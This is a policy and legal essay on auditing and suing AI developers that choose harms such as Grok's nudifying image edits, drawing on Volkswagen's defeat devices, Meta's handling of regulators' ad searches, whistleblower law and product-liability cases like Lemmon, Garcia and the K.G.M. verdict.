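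The Crime and Policing Act 2026 includes a technology testing defence, which lets a government minister authorise particular organisations to test AI systems, under conditions, without committing the offences that the test would otherwise involve. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the government intended to let technology companies and child safety charities test models before release. The defence also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can also permit organisations to possess a generator made for producing child sexual abuse images to find out what it can do.

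The defence was still not operational in November 2026. It depends on regulations that Parliament has to approve in draft, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*.

In the meantime, researchers use substitutes. They may test separately whether a system produces adult nudity and whether it produces innocent pictures of children, or use consenting adults in place of victims. Mai and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to the illegal material, because a model may represent that material differently and offenders may adapt models in ways the substitutes don't imitate. Examining a model's internal activity avoids producing images but requires a copy of the model, which the developer of a closed product would have to supply.

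These limits favour developers with something to hide, because a careless or complicit company can say that nobody has shown its safeguards fail. They also prevent a careful company from proving that its safeguards work. Once the British defence is operating, authorised testers could settle some of these disputes, but the defence protects only the tester and doesn't by itself oblige a developer to fix anything. Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the company and wait for a fix before publishing. Mai and colleagues point out that this custom assumes the company wants to fix it. Many nudification services profit from the flaw the researchers have found, and a private report would only help them avoid detection.

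## Auditing a company that has reasons to hide its choices

In a cooperative audit, which the company agrees to and helps with, an auditor can ask engineers what worries them and expect a useful answer. If the company has chosen a harm and could lose revenue or a lawsuit by admitting it, the same question may produce a prepared statement and selected documents. An adversarial audit, or inspection, has to establish the facts even if the company wants to hide them.

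One company may need both audits that rely on its cooperation and audits that don't. A developer might welcome help in finding out whether its model leaks customers' data, but resist any inquiry into a popular feature that digitally undresses people in photos.

### What changes when the company is unwilling

| | Cooperative audit | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company and the auditor agree on it | The law or the inspector sets it, and the inspector can widen it |
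| Payment | The company hires the auditor | Public money or an industry levy pays an inspector the company did not choose |
| Records | The company offers them or lists them in a contract | The company has a legal duty to keep and produce whatever bears on the question |
| Notice | Visits and tests take place by appointment | Some happen without warning |

European car testing shows why it matters who chooses and pays the tester. A manufacturer needs a national authority's approval before it can sell a new model in the EU, and bodies called technical services carry out the tests. *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) summarises the faults a European Parliament inquiry found in the old system. Manufacturers could choose their technical service, and most testing took place in their own laboratories. The authorities and testers did only the legal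 minimum, and fees were a significant part of their revenue. A strict tester in that position risks losing a customer. The inspected company can still pay for the tests, for example through a levy, as long as it can't decide who receives the money.

Inspectors can easily test a public chatbot without warning the company, because anyone can open an account. Getting internal records without warning is harder, because inspectors usually need the company's staff to retrieve them. An order to preserve documents should therefore arrive no later than the first request to see them.

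### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold cars that passed an official test and then behaved differently on the road. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States, which was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that includes a serious health hazard. According to prosecutors in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people involved decided to cheat when they realised that they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers. Their software recognised the standard laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test.

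On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States and admitted to installing such software in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

The researchers exposed the gap without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean in normal use, and chose models that met the stricter American limits. It commissioned West Virginia University to drive three cars around California in 2013 with portable measuring equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results, and the university team later identified the cars.

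| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly rural route | No data |

These figures showed a gap but not its cause. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested, and experts already knew that many diesels emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. A badly tuned engine could have produced a similar pattern.

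In 2014 the ICCT alerted the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the California Air Resources Board (CARB) and Volkswagen. CARB tested the cars again and asked the company increasingly specific questions. According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen staff replied for more than 18 months with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that the company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation.

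In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It also had to accept an outside monitor for at least three years and test its cars on the road with the type of equipment used to catch it.

### How Europe changed its tests

In 2011 the EU's own scientists reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions, and the European Commission was already developing a road test when the scandal broke. The scandal sped up the legislation, and since September 2017 new models have had to pass a test in real traffic as well as one in the laboratory. The road limit for NOx was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but the EU cut the multiple to 1.43 and then, in September 2023, to 1.1.

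The new test seems to have worked. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) describes road tests of 117 cars by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. All of the roughly 90 cars that had to pass a road test for approval met their limits. Most of the older diesels far exceeded their laboratory limits, some emitting several grams per kilometre against a limit of 80 or 180 milligrams. But the scientists drove within the conditions that the rules define, which exclude aggressive driving and temperatures below minus 7°C. The European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might design cars to suit the new test.

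Other reforms made the system more like an inspection. Authorities now have to test cars already in use, sometimes without warning, and recognised outside groups may run tests too. The Commission can withdraw approvals and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Manufacturers must also declare every way a car changes its emission controls in particular conditions. If a tester later finds an undeclared change, the manufacturer has broken the rules, whatever its reason.

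A similar duty would suit AI products. A regulator could make developers declare each mode, subscription tier and country in which a safeguard is weaker, and treat any undeclared difference as a violation without having to prove intent. AI products are harder to test than cars, though. The law sets a numerical limit on NOx emissions, whereas testers of an AI product have to judge whether a picture sexualises a real person without consent. A developer can also change a hosted chatbot overnight, so a single approval test would reveal less about it than about a car.

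New powers also achieve little if nobody uses them. By early 2019 no EU member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules, although several had imposed fines under consumer or commercial law. The new rules required the Netherlands to check emissions on a minimum of only three cars a year. The EPA moved faster. One week after it first accused Volkswagen, it announced that it would screen for cheating software, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

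### Meta and the Japanese regulators' searches

A regulator that checks a company in a predictable way can also get a misleading picture of it. At the end of 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising, in an article that also appeared in Interaksyon as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*. Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching its public library of the advertisements on its platforms to check its work against scams, which one document called a "simple test".

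Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent advertisements. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking advertisements from both the library and Meta's platforms. The documents describe this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams.

According to Identity Week, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters it was "disingenuous" to suggest the company had set out to mislead anyone. He said that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by half.

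Stone has a point, because deleting a fraudulent advertisement protects the people who would have seen it, whereas Volkswagen's software made no car cleaner on the road. But Meta concentrated on the advertisements that regulators were likely to find, so the regulators' searches no longer gave a fair sample of the rest. The fall in user reports is better evidence, although people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* cites Meta's finding that in 2023 it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports. A regulator could vary its searches without notice and compare the results with complaints to banks and the police, which Meta doesn't control.

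### Grok's absence from X's risk reports

The audited company can also leave a product out of the examination. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual reports under this law. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its network.

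X might argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed. Her full study has not yet appeared, and the European Commission, which is investigating X, has not settled the question.

Because of the narrow scope, X discussed protecting children mostly in terms of age checks and access to the platform. In one report, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" because, it said, its controls were managing the risk. An auditor who checked only whether those controls existed would have had no reason to examine Grok's image editor.

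The omission doesn't prove that X was hiding anything, because its lawyers may have read the law narrowly. Either way, a regulator can remedy it by defining the scope as everything a user can reach through the platform and requiring the company to list what it has excluded and why. That list would also help establish later what the company had considered.

### Records that reveal a choice

Even a well-designed test of outputs covers only the requests the testers made, under the conditions they used. Testing features separately can miss what they do together. Mai and colleagues cite research in which an editing operation restored a model's ability to produce nudity after developers thought they had removed it. The face-swap study also showed that a careless developer can get the same score as a complicit one.

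To find out what a company decided, an inspector needs its records. Four kinds are especially useful:

- Launch approvals can show who agreed to release a feature, what risks they knew about and which alternatives they rejected. According to the prosecutors, Volkswagen staff disagreed about the diesel project at a meeting, and a manager then authorised it knowing that the cars could pass only with the cheating software.
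- Experiments can show what the company learned about a safeguard. If a developer tried a stricter filter, saw both abuse and usage fall, and then removed it, the developer knew what it was trading away.
- Staffing and budget records can show how much the company was willing to spend on preventing harm. Platformer describes an internal limit on how much revenue Meta would give up to act against suspicious advertisers. The limit was 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of 2025. Meta said that it was not a hard limit.
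- Change histories can show when someone weakened or removed a safeguard, who approved this and what reason they gave.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A developer may remove a filter because it blocked too many harmless requests, and a safety team may be small because the company is small. An explicit limit on enforcement costs is harder to explain innocently, because someone had to decide how much preventing harm was worth. Records are most persuasive when they show a sequence of events, such as an experiment that revealed a danger followed by an approval that mentions the experiment.

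Companies can also destroy records or avoid creating them. Volkswagen's guilty plea shows that destroying records can itself be a crime, at least once an investigation is under way. A regulator could discourage companies from not keeping records by requiring developers to write down why they launched a feature or weakened a safeguard, and treating a missing entry as a violation.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

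Employees can tell an inspector about documents the inspector might not know to ask for, and they can describe decisions that nobody wrote down. But they risk their jobs by speaking up, and one former xAI engineer says he lost his for doing so.

Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and later led work on research tools for Grok, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He alleged that xAI had fired him the previous September for raising safety concerns, just before he was due to present them to its leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his claim that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" the company would break the law, for example by promoting discrimination or helping to spread weapons of mass destruction.

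According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), Kim alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, tried to avoid EU-required safety testing for a model called Grok Code 1. Kim does not blame Musk, who he says had directed the company to do proper safety testing.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on the lawsuit. In October 2026 Kim repeated his account to the New York City Council, as Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported. A SpaceX manager testified at the same hearing that she did not know about his dismissal, and the Council's speaker told reporters that she did not believe her.

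Kim's claims remain allegations, and he is seeking damages. They also provide little evidence about Grok's image tools, because the reported warnings concern weapons and discrimination, and he left about three months before xAI opened image editing to everyone on X. The case could still matter for oversight, because a court can order the company to hand over its messages about testing.

### What the law protects

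California's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, bars employers from retaliating against staff who report suspected violations to the authorities or a manager. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary of the case, suggests that a ruling for Kim could strengthen protection for people who complain internally rather than to regulators or the press.

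The section applies if the employee reasonably believes that the information reveals a violation of federal, state or local law. xAI could therefore argue that Kim was predicting violations rather than reporting one, and that European testing rules don't count. The same condition means the section may not protect an employee who warns managers about a harmful feature that the company chose and no law yet prohibits.

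California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act goes further in one respect. Since January 2026 it has protected employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a danger, even if nobody has broken the law. But the danger must be catastrophic, meaning it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Act came too late for Kim, and an engineer's objection to a nudification feature would be unlikely to meet its threshold. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026.

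### Telling the developer first

Outside researchers who find a problem have to decide whom to tell. Coordinated disclosure, the computer security custom of telling the company privately before publishing, protects users because attackers don't learn of the flaw before it is fixed. When the company chose the harm, there may be no fix to wait for. People continue to be harmed during the delay, and the company gains time to prepare its defence.

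Volkswagen had such a warning in 2014 and spent the following months misleading regulators. The ICCT had also told the regulators. If it had told only the company and waited for a repair, Volkswagen could have given the same technical excuses to researchers who had no power to demand documents.

Computer security also has organisations that receive reports and coordinate the response, such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States. Mai and colleagues point out that no comparable body exists for the misuse of generative AI. They leave open whom researchers should notify, and how anyone could verify a report without creating illegal images.

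Researchers often can't tell at first whether a flaw is an accident. They could notify the company and a regulator on the same day, set a short deadline, and then publish that the problem exists, leaving out the prompts that would help others exploit it. A company willing to fix the problem loses little from this, although it may be embarrassed that the regulator knows. If the company openly sells nudification, researchers have no reason to notify it first.

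### Cost, trade secrets and honest companies

Inspections cost money, and many will find nothing. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, put the university's award for the Volkswagen study at about $69,387, a tiny fraction of the $4.3 billion in penalties. This comparison makes inspections look cheaper than they are, since it leaves out the studies that found no fraud and what regulators spent following up this one.

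Regulators can reduce the cost of auditing by screening first. The portable equipment for Europe's road test costs around €80,000, but the European Court of Auditors notes that cheaper sensors can usually identify the worst polluters for further testing. In the United States, authorities repeat about 15% of manufacturers' approval tests, choosing some at random and others by risk. An AI regulator could likewise send each product a few hundred ordinary requests and demand records only where the results contradict what the developer declared.

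Companies also worry about trade secrets, with some justification. Launch documents can reveal future products, and a leaked model could help competitors and criminals. But an inspector can read a document without publishing it. European car manufacturers declare their emission strategies to the approval authority and give outside testers only the data needed to run a test. Inspectors trying to find out who removed a filter from an image editor would rarely need the model itself. They should request only information about the feature in question and face penalties if they leak what they see.

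The objection that inspections burden honest companies is stronger, because those companies pay for checks they did nothing to provoke. But inspections also help protect them from competitors that cheat. The BMW in the West Virginia study met the limit on most routes, and BMW was competing with Volkswagen, which had avoided much of the difficulty of building a clean diesel. Similarly, a developer that refuses to let its model undress people in photographs loses customers to one that allows it, unless someone checks.

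Keeping records takes up a larger share of staff time at small developers, so they have more reason to complain about it. Regulators could reduce record-keeping duties for products with few users, but a nudification service with a few thousand customers can harm thousands of people.

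## When a product that works as designed is defective

An injured person needs a legal claim to get compensation, even if records show why a company left out a safeguard. Product liability can provide that claim when the developer chose the harm, because a court may find a product defective even though it worked as its maker planned.

### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) illustrates a manufacturing defect with a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. The bottle departs from its blueprint. A design defect is a fault in the blueprint itself, so every unit has it. A company fails to warn if it doesn't tell consumers about a danger they couldn't easily see.

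Only a manufacturing defect resembles an accident. For example, a maker that meant to produce a sound bottle but produced a cracked one is liable even if it took every precaution. In a design case, the product matches the plan, and the dispute is about whether the plan was acceptable. A developer that deliberately omits a filter therefore can't defend itself by showing that its image generator worked as designed. Not every design defect is a chosen harm, though, since engineers can choose a design without realising that it is dangerous.

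Manufacturing defects are rare in software because every copy is the same. One might occur if a server mistakenly ran an old version of a product that lacked its filter. Trained models are harder to classify, because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 departed from the company's published rules for its models, so a claimant could treat those rules as the intended design and the update as a manufacturing defect. But every user received the same model, which suggests a design defect. If a developer considered a filter and decided against it, any defect is clearly one of design.

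Warnings don't help much with nudification, because the user already knows what he is doing to the photograph and the woman in it never sees the warning. Warnings matter more for products that can harm their own users, such as companion chatbots.

### Two tests for a bad design

Under the older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The American Law Institute adopted this test in its 1965 Restatement. It works well for hidden dangers but badly for a nudification app, whose buyer gets exactly what he expected. The injured person is someone else, and she doesn't need to have bought anything to sue. As Sharkey explains, in the early twentieth century American courts abandoned the rule that only a direct customer could sue, after which even a pedestrian hit by a defective car could sue its manufacturer. A court would still have to decide whose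 expectations count. People who post holiday photographs on X, for example, probably don't expect the platform's own chatbot to undress them in the replies.

Most American courts now judge designs mainly by a risk-utility test, weighing a design's benefits against its dangers. The 1998 Restatement is stricter and requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the risk while keeping the product's useful features. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this requirement, but a practical alternative helps a claimant under any version of the test.

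California lets claimants use either approach. Its risk-utility test considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost, according to SCOCAblog's article on the state's law, *The platform is the product*. Under a 1978 California Supreme Court ruling, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This helps claimants against AI developers, which hold most of the evidence about those benefits and risks.

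An alternative design is often easy to find for image tools, because competitors sell versions with filters. The developer's own later repair is less useful as evidence, because federal courts don't allow a repair made after the injury as proof that the original design was defective, although they may admit it if the company denies that a repair was feasible. This rule might exclude xAI's block of January 2026, but not the limit it placed on uploaded photographs in August 2025, which came before the flood of images.

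### Does profit from the harmful use count?

Suppose a company sells an image editor without a filter for sexualised edits of real people. The figures are invented. In one year, users make 50,000 such pictures without the consent of the people shown. The harm averages $400 a picture, since many of those people never find out but a few suffer badly. A filter would block 90% of the pictures. It would cost $2 million to run and would wrongly refuse 100,000 harmless edits, which users value at $5 each. The company would also lose $24 million in profit from subscribers who pay to undress people in pictures.

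| Effect of adding the filter | Profit from harmful use left out | Profit from harmful use counted |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided (45,000 pictures at $400) | +$18 million | +$18 million |
| Running cost | −$2 million | −$2 million |
| Harmless edits refused | −$0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| Lost profit from harmful use | Not counted | −$24 million |
| **Balance** | **+$15.5 million** | **−$8.5 million** |

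The filter is clearly worth having, and the design without it is defective, unless the profit counts in the design's favor. The commentary to the 1998 Restatement says that damage to a company's earnings is not a factor in judging a design. If it were, a danger would be easier to defend the more a company earned from it.

These subscribers are paying to violate someone, so a court that counted their enjoyment as utility would be treating the injury as a benefit. An economist might disagree, citing the $24 million as evidence of how much subscribers value the feature. Consumers' enjoyment does normally count, even when it comes from something dangerous, such as a motorcycle's speed. The economist's argument is stronger for lawful uses. If the filter also blocked explicit pictures of invented adults, the calculation should include the loss to the people who create them.

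The result also depends on the estimate of harm. If each picture did more than about $589 of harm, the filter would be worth installing even with the profit counted. Nobody has a reliable figure for the average harm of a fake nude, so the parties' experts could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

### Designs with no acceptable version

The alternative-design requirement is hard to apply to a single-purpose nudification app. The app's only function is to undress people in images, so no safer version could keep that function. Its developer could argue that the app is therefore not defective.

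Under the Restatement's commentary on "manifestly unreasonable design", a court may hold a maker liable without proof of a safer alternative design if the product is dangerous enough and has little enough social value. One example is an exploding cigar that burns the smoker's face. No safer cigar would explode in the same way, but a court can decide that nobody should sell it.

Another example in the commentary, a toy gun that fires hard pellets, shows that whether a product has a safer alternative depends on how its purpose is described. A gun with softer pellets is an alternative if the purpose is to let children play at shooting, but not if it is defined more narrowly as shooting pellets that can injure. A nudification company would likewise prefer the narrow description of its app, while a claimant might call the app a photo editor that lacks a filter.

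Nudification apps seem to fit the category, but few courts have relied on it. The Restatement describes it as an idea that several courts have suggested. Courts have refused to treat whole classes of widely used products, such as alcohol, as defective merely because they are dangerous. Grok would almost certainly fall outside the category because most of what it does is lawful. Someone suing xAI would instead have to argue that the missing safeguard made Grok defective, and could probably describe an alternative design easily.

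### A speed filter and three deaths

The modern cases on software design begin with *Lemmon v. Snap*. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's speed filter, which added the phone's current speed to a photo or video. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100, and that Snap knew this. They pointed to news reports, a petition and earlier crashes.

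Snap's filter displayed speeds as intended, so it did not malfunction. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states let the parents' case proceed. It held that they were suing Snap as a product designer with a duty not to create unreasonable risks, not as the publisher of someone else's post.

The court decided only that the law protecting platforms from liability for users' content did not block the claim, and did not decide whether the filter was defective. Snap removed the filter the following month. Despite the narrow ruling, lawyers have built many later cases on *Lemmon* because it allows a claimant to challenge a feature without challenging what anyone posted.

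### A chatbot and a teenager's suicide

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense, sometimes sexual conversations with the app's chatbots. She alleged that the company designed the characters to seem human and released the app to children without adequate protection. She also sued Google, which she said had helped develop the technology.

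In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including those for design defect and failure to warn. She treated the app as a product for claims about its features, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction may be hard to maintain at trial. When a character tells a child it loves him, the words are both a result of the app's design and an expression of an idea, and a jury would need to decide whether the design or the idea contributed to the child's death.

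The case never reached a jury, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not disclose. The earlier ruling has led other claimants to try similar arguments, but the judge decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a case. The judge did not find that Character.AI was defective or caused the death, and other judges don't have to follow the ruling.

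### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached a verdict on design, though not on product liability. A 20-year-old woman, identified as K.G.M., alleged that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, rather than on particular videos. Before the trial Meta argued that content was the real cause of the alleged injury, but the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) declined to end the case on that ground.

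The jury found that both companies had designed their products negligently and failed to warn of the dangers. Ten jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question and two sided with the companies, according to Good Morning America. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

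| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| **Total** | **$3 million** | **$3 million** | **$6 million** |

Google, which owns YouTube, replied that the case "misunderstands YouTube", which it called a responsibly built streaming platform and not a social media site, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million in social* (2026). In June, the trial judge refused to grant a new trial. She upheld the finding that Instagram's design was a substantial factor in the harm, according to *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google for Social Media* by the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents claimants in these cases. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social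 media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July.

The verdict was meant to help the parties value thousands of similar claims, but one jury is a small sample. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases the court selected either settled or dropped their claims. Another trial began in late October, but Meta settled with both claimants around that time, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Settlements give claimants money sooner but leave courts with fewer decisions about which designs are defective.

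### Is software a product?

Companies have often responded to such claims by arguing that software is a service. Strict product liability developed around mass-produced objects, while courts judge services, such as a doctor's advice, by whether the provider took reasonable care. Judges have disagreed about whether an app is a product or a service.

In K.G.M.'s case, the jury never considered the product liability claims because the judge had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products. According to SCOCAblog, she reasoned that people cannot touch a platform and that each person uses it differently. She compared applying product law to "trying to fit a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole" and thought negligence was more adaptable.

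According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2024), a federal judge handling parallel cases partly rejected the companies' "all or nothing" arguments and asked whether each function of the platforms was sufficiently like a physical product. Another California court, in a case about teenagers who bought fentanyl through Snapchat, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue.

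| Case | What the court treated as a product |
|---|---|
| California social media cases, including K.G.M. | Nothing, but negligence claims could proceed |
| Federal social media cases | Particular functions, judged one at a time |
| *Neville v. Snap*, on fentanyl sales | Left open at an early stage |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The app's features, but not the ideas in its output |

SCOCAblog argues that apps should count as products because companies design them once and distribute them to millions. Sharkey reaches a similar conclusion about AI based on the scale of the harm it can cause. Their arguments are persuasive for an image generator, which provides no individual human service. However, the product label may matter less than both sides suggest. K.G.M. won without it because negligence also covers careless design. Without the label, a claimant must show that the company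 behaved unreasonably, but evidence of a deliberate decision makes that easier.

### Is the output speech?

The other defence relies on the First Amendment. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, holding its developer liable for them could amount to punishing speech. Courts have long been cautious about imposing such liability. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for a mushroom guide whose errors had led two readers to eat poisonous fungi, reasoning that product liability law covered the physical book but not the ideas in it.

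The First Amendment defence has partly succeeded in lawsuits over social media features. In the federal cases, the judge found that the amendment protected the companies' choices about when to send notifications of their own content. The judge allowed claims over missing parental controls and weak age checks to continue, because a company can fix both without changing what it publishes.

In *Garcia*, the company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the words as speech. The parties settled before she had to decide that question on a full record. An appeals court ruling on it could have affected every developer in the country.

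The defence is harder to assess for nudification tools, because the picture itself causes the injury. But the claimant can point to an earlier design decision to let the tool accept a stranger's photograph without a filter. A developer could add that filter and still let users generate pictures of any invented subject.

### What proof of knowledge adds

A claimant can win a design defect case without proving that the company knew of the danger. If the claimant does prove it, the court can add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the harm and are meant to punish and deter.

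*Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) is the best-known example. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company could have improved it for a few dollars a car. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount.

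The court held that Ford's conscious disregard of people's safety was enough for punitive damages, even though Ford had not intended to hurt anyone. That standard is closer to recklessness than to purpose. California also requires that someone senior, such as a director or managing agent, authorised or approved the conduct. A launch approval that mentions an engineer's warning might meet that requirement, but a warning that nobody senior read would not.

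Under the risk-utility test, companies must weigh safety against cost, yet the court in *Grimshaw* condemned Ford for weighing lives against profits. The two are compatible if Ford's fault lay in what it weighed against safety, rather than in weighing at all. On that reading, a developer that compares the harm a filter prevents with the harmless edits it blocks is doing what the test requires, but one that compares the harm with income from abusive subscribers is repeating Ford's fault. Jurors may not draw this distinction, which gives companies a reason to avoid writing such comparisons down.

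The US Supreme Court has limited punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and that the limit might be an equal amount when compensation is already substantial. A higher ratio may be acceptable if especially bad conduct caused only a small financial loss. The punitive damages in K.G.M. equaled the compensation, which is within these limits.

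The limit weakens deterrence when a product injures many people and few of them sue. The invented image editor earns $24 million a year from harmful use. If each successful claimant receives $20,000 in compensation and punitive damages are nine times that amount, each case costs the company $200,000, so 120 successful cases would cancel the profit. If punitive damages only equaled compensation, it would take 600. The editor's users made 50,000 pictures, but many of the people in them will never learn of the pictures or be able to afford a lawyer.

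### When insurance doesn't pay

Proof that a company knew about a harm can also reduce the compensation an injured person receives, because the company's insurance may not cover it. Standard American business liability policies cover accidents and exclude injury that the insured company "expected or intended". For claims such as invasion of privacy, they similarly exclude knowing violations of another person's rights. Insurers have good reason for these terms, because a company insured against its own deliberate harm would have less reason to avoid it. California law forbids insurers to cover wilful acts.

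Suppose a small app company has a $1 million insurance policy and almost no other assets, and a woman wins a $500,000 verdict against it. The insurer would probably pay if the jury found the company careless, but it could refuse if the jury found that the company knew the injury would follow, and she might then collect nothing. So claimants' lawyers often allege negligence alongside knowledge, even when they have strong evidence of a deliberate decision. Recklessness can be the most valuable finding for a claimant, because it can support punitive damages and many courts don't treat it as expecting the injury. The punitive damages may still go unpaid, because some states, including California, don't allow insurance for them.

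This problem matters mainly for the small companies behind many nudification apps, since Meta and xAI can pay victims from their own funds. Where victims depend on insurance, a state could require these small companies to contribute to a compensation fund, but a company that sells an unlawful service is unlikely to pay into one.

### Suing over the promise

Many people whose photographs Grok altered may have no product liability claim. Sharkey notes that these cases typically concern physical injury or property damage, which don't include humiliation. Virginia and Oregon avoided this obstacle by suing xAI and related companies under consumer protection law on 23 November 2026. A state can bring such a case without proving that software is a product or that a specific picture injured a specific woman.

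Popular AI compares the two suits, and *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) gives more detail about Oregon's.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegations | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks | The companies gave misleading assurances, failed to disclose known defects, and acted unconscionably by offering Grok without adequate safeguards |
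| Maximum penalty for each wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other remedies sought | A court order, restitution for consumers and the return of gains | A court order, the return of gains and legal fees |

Virginia argues that for these companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", AsiaOne reports. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleges that they "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026). Oregon says the missing or inadequate protections included testing before release, filters on prompts and outputs, and evaluation by outsiders.

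xAI again blames users, who it says worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It adds that its software screens every prompt before making an image and checks every output afterwards. If those checks were already running in December 2025, Oregon's claim about missing filters becomes harder to prove, and the company would have to explain why they let so much through. The statement describes present practice and doesn't give a starting date.

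To show knowledge, Oregon cites reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The increase suggests that the companies could see a growing problem, but X also reports material unrelated to Grok, and better detection can also raise the number. A letter from state attorneys general in January gave xAI more direct notice, though it bears only on what the company did afterwards. They wrote that the ability to make non-consensual intimate images appeared to be "a feature, not a bug", according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

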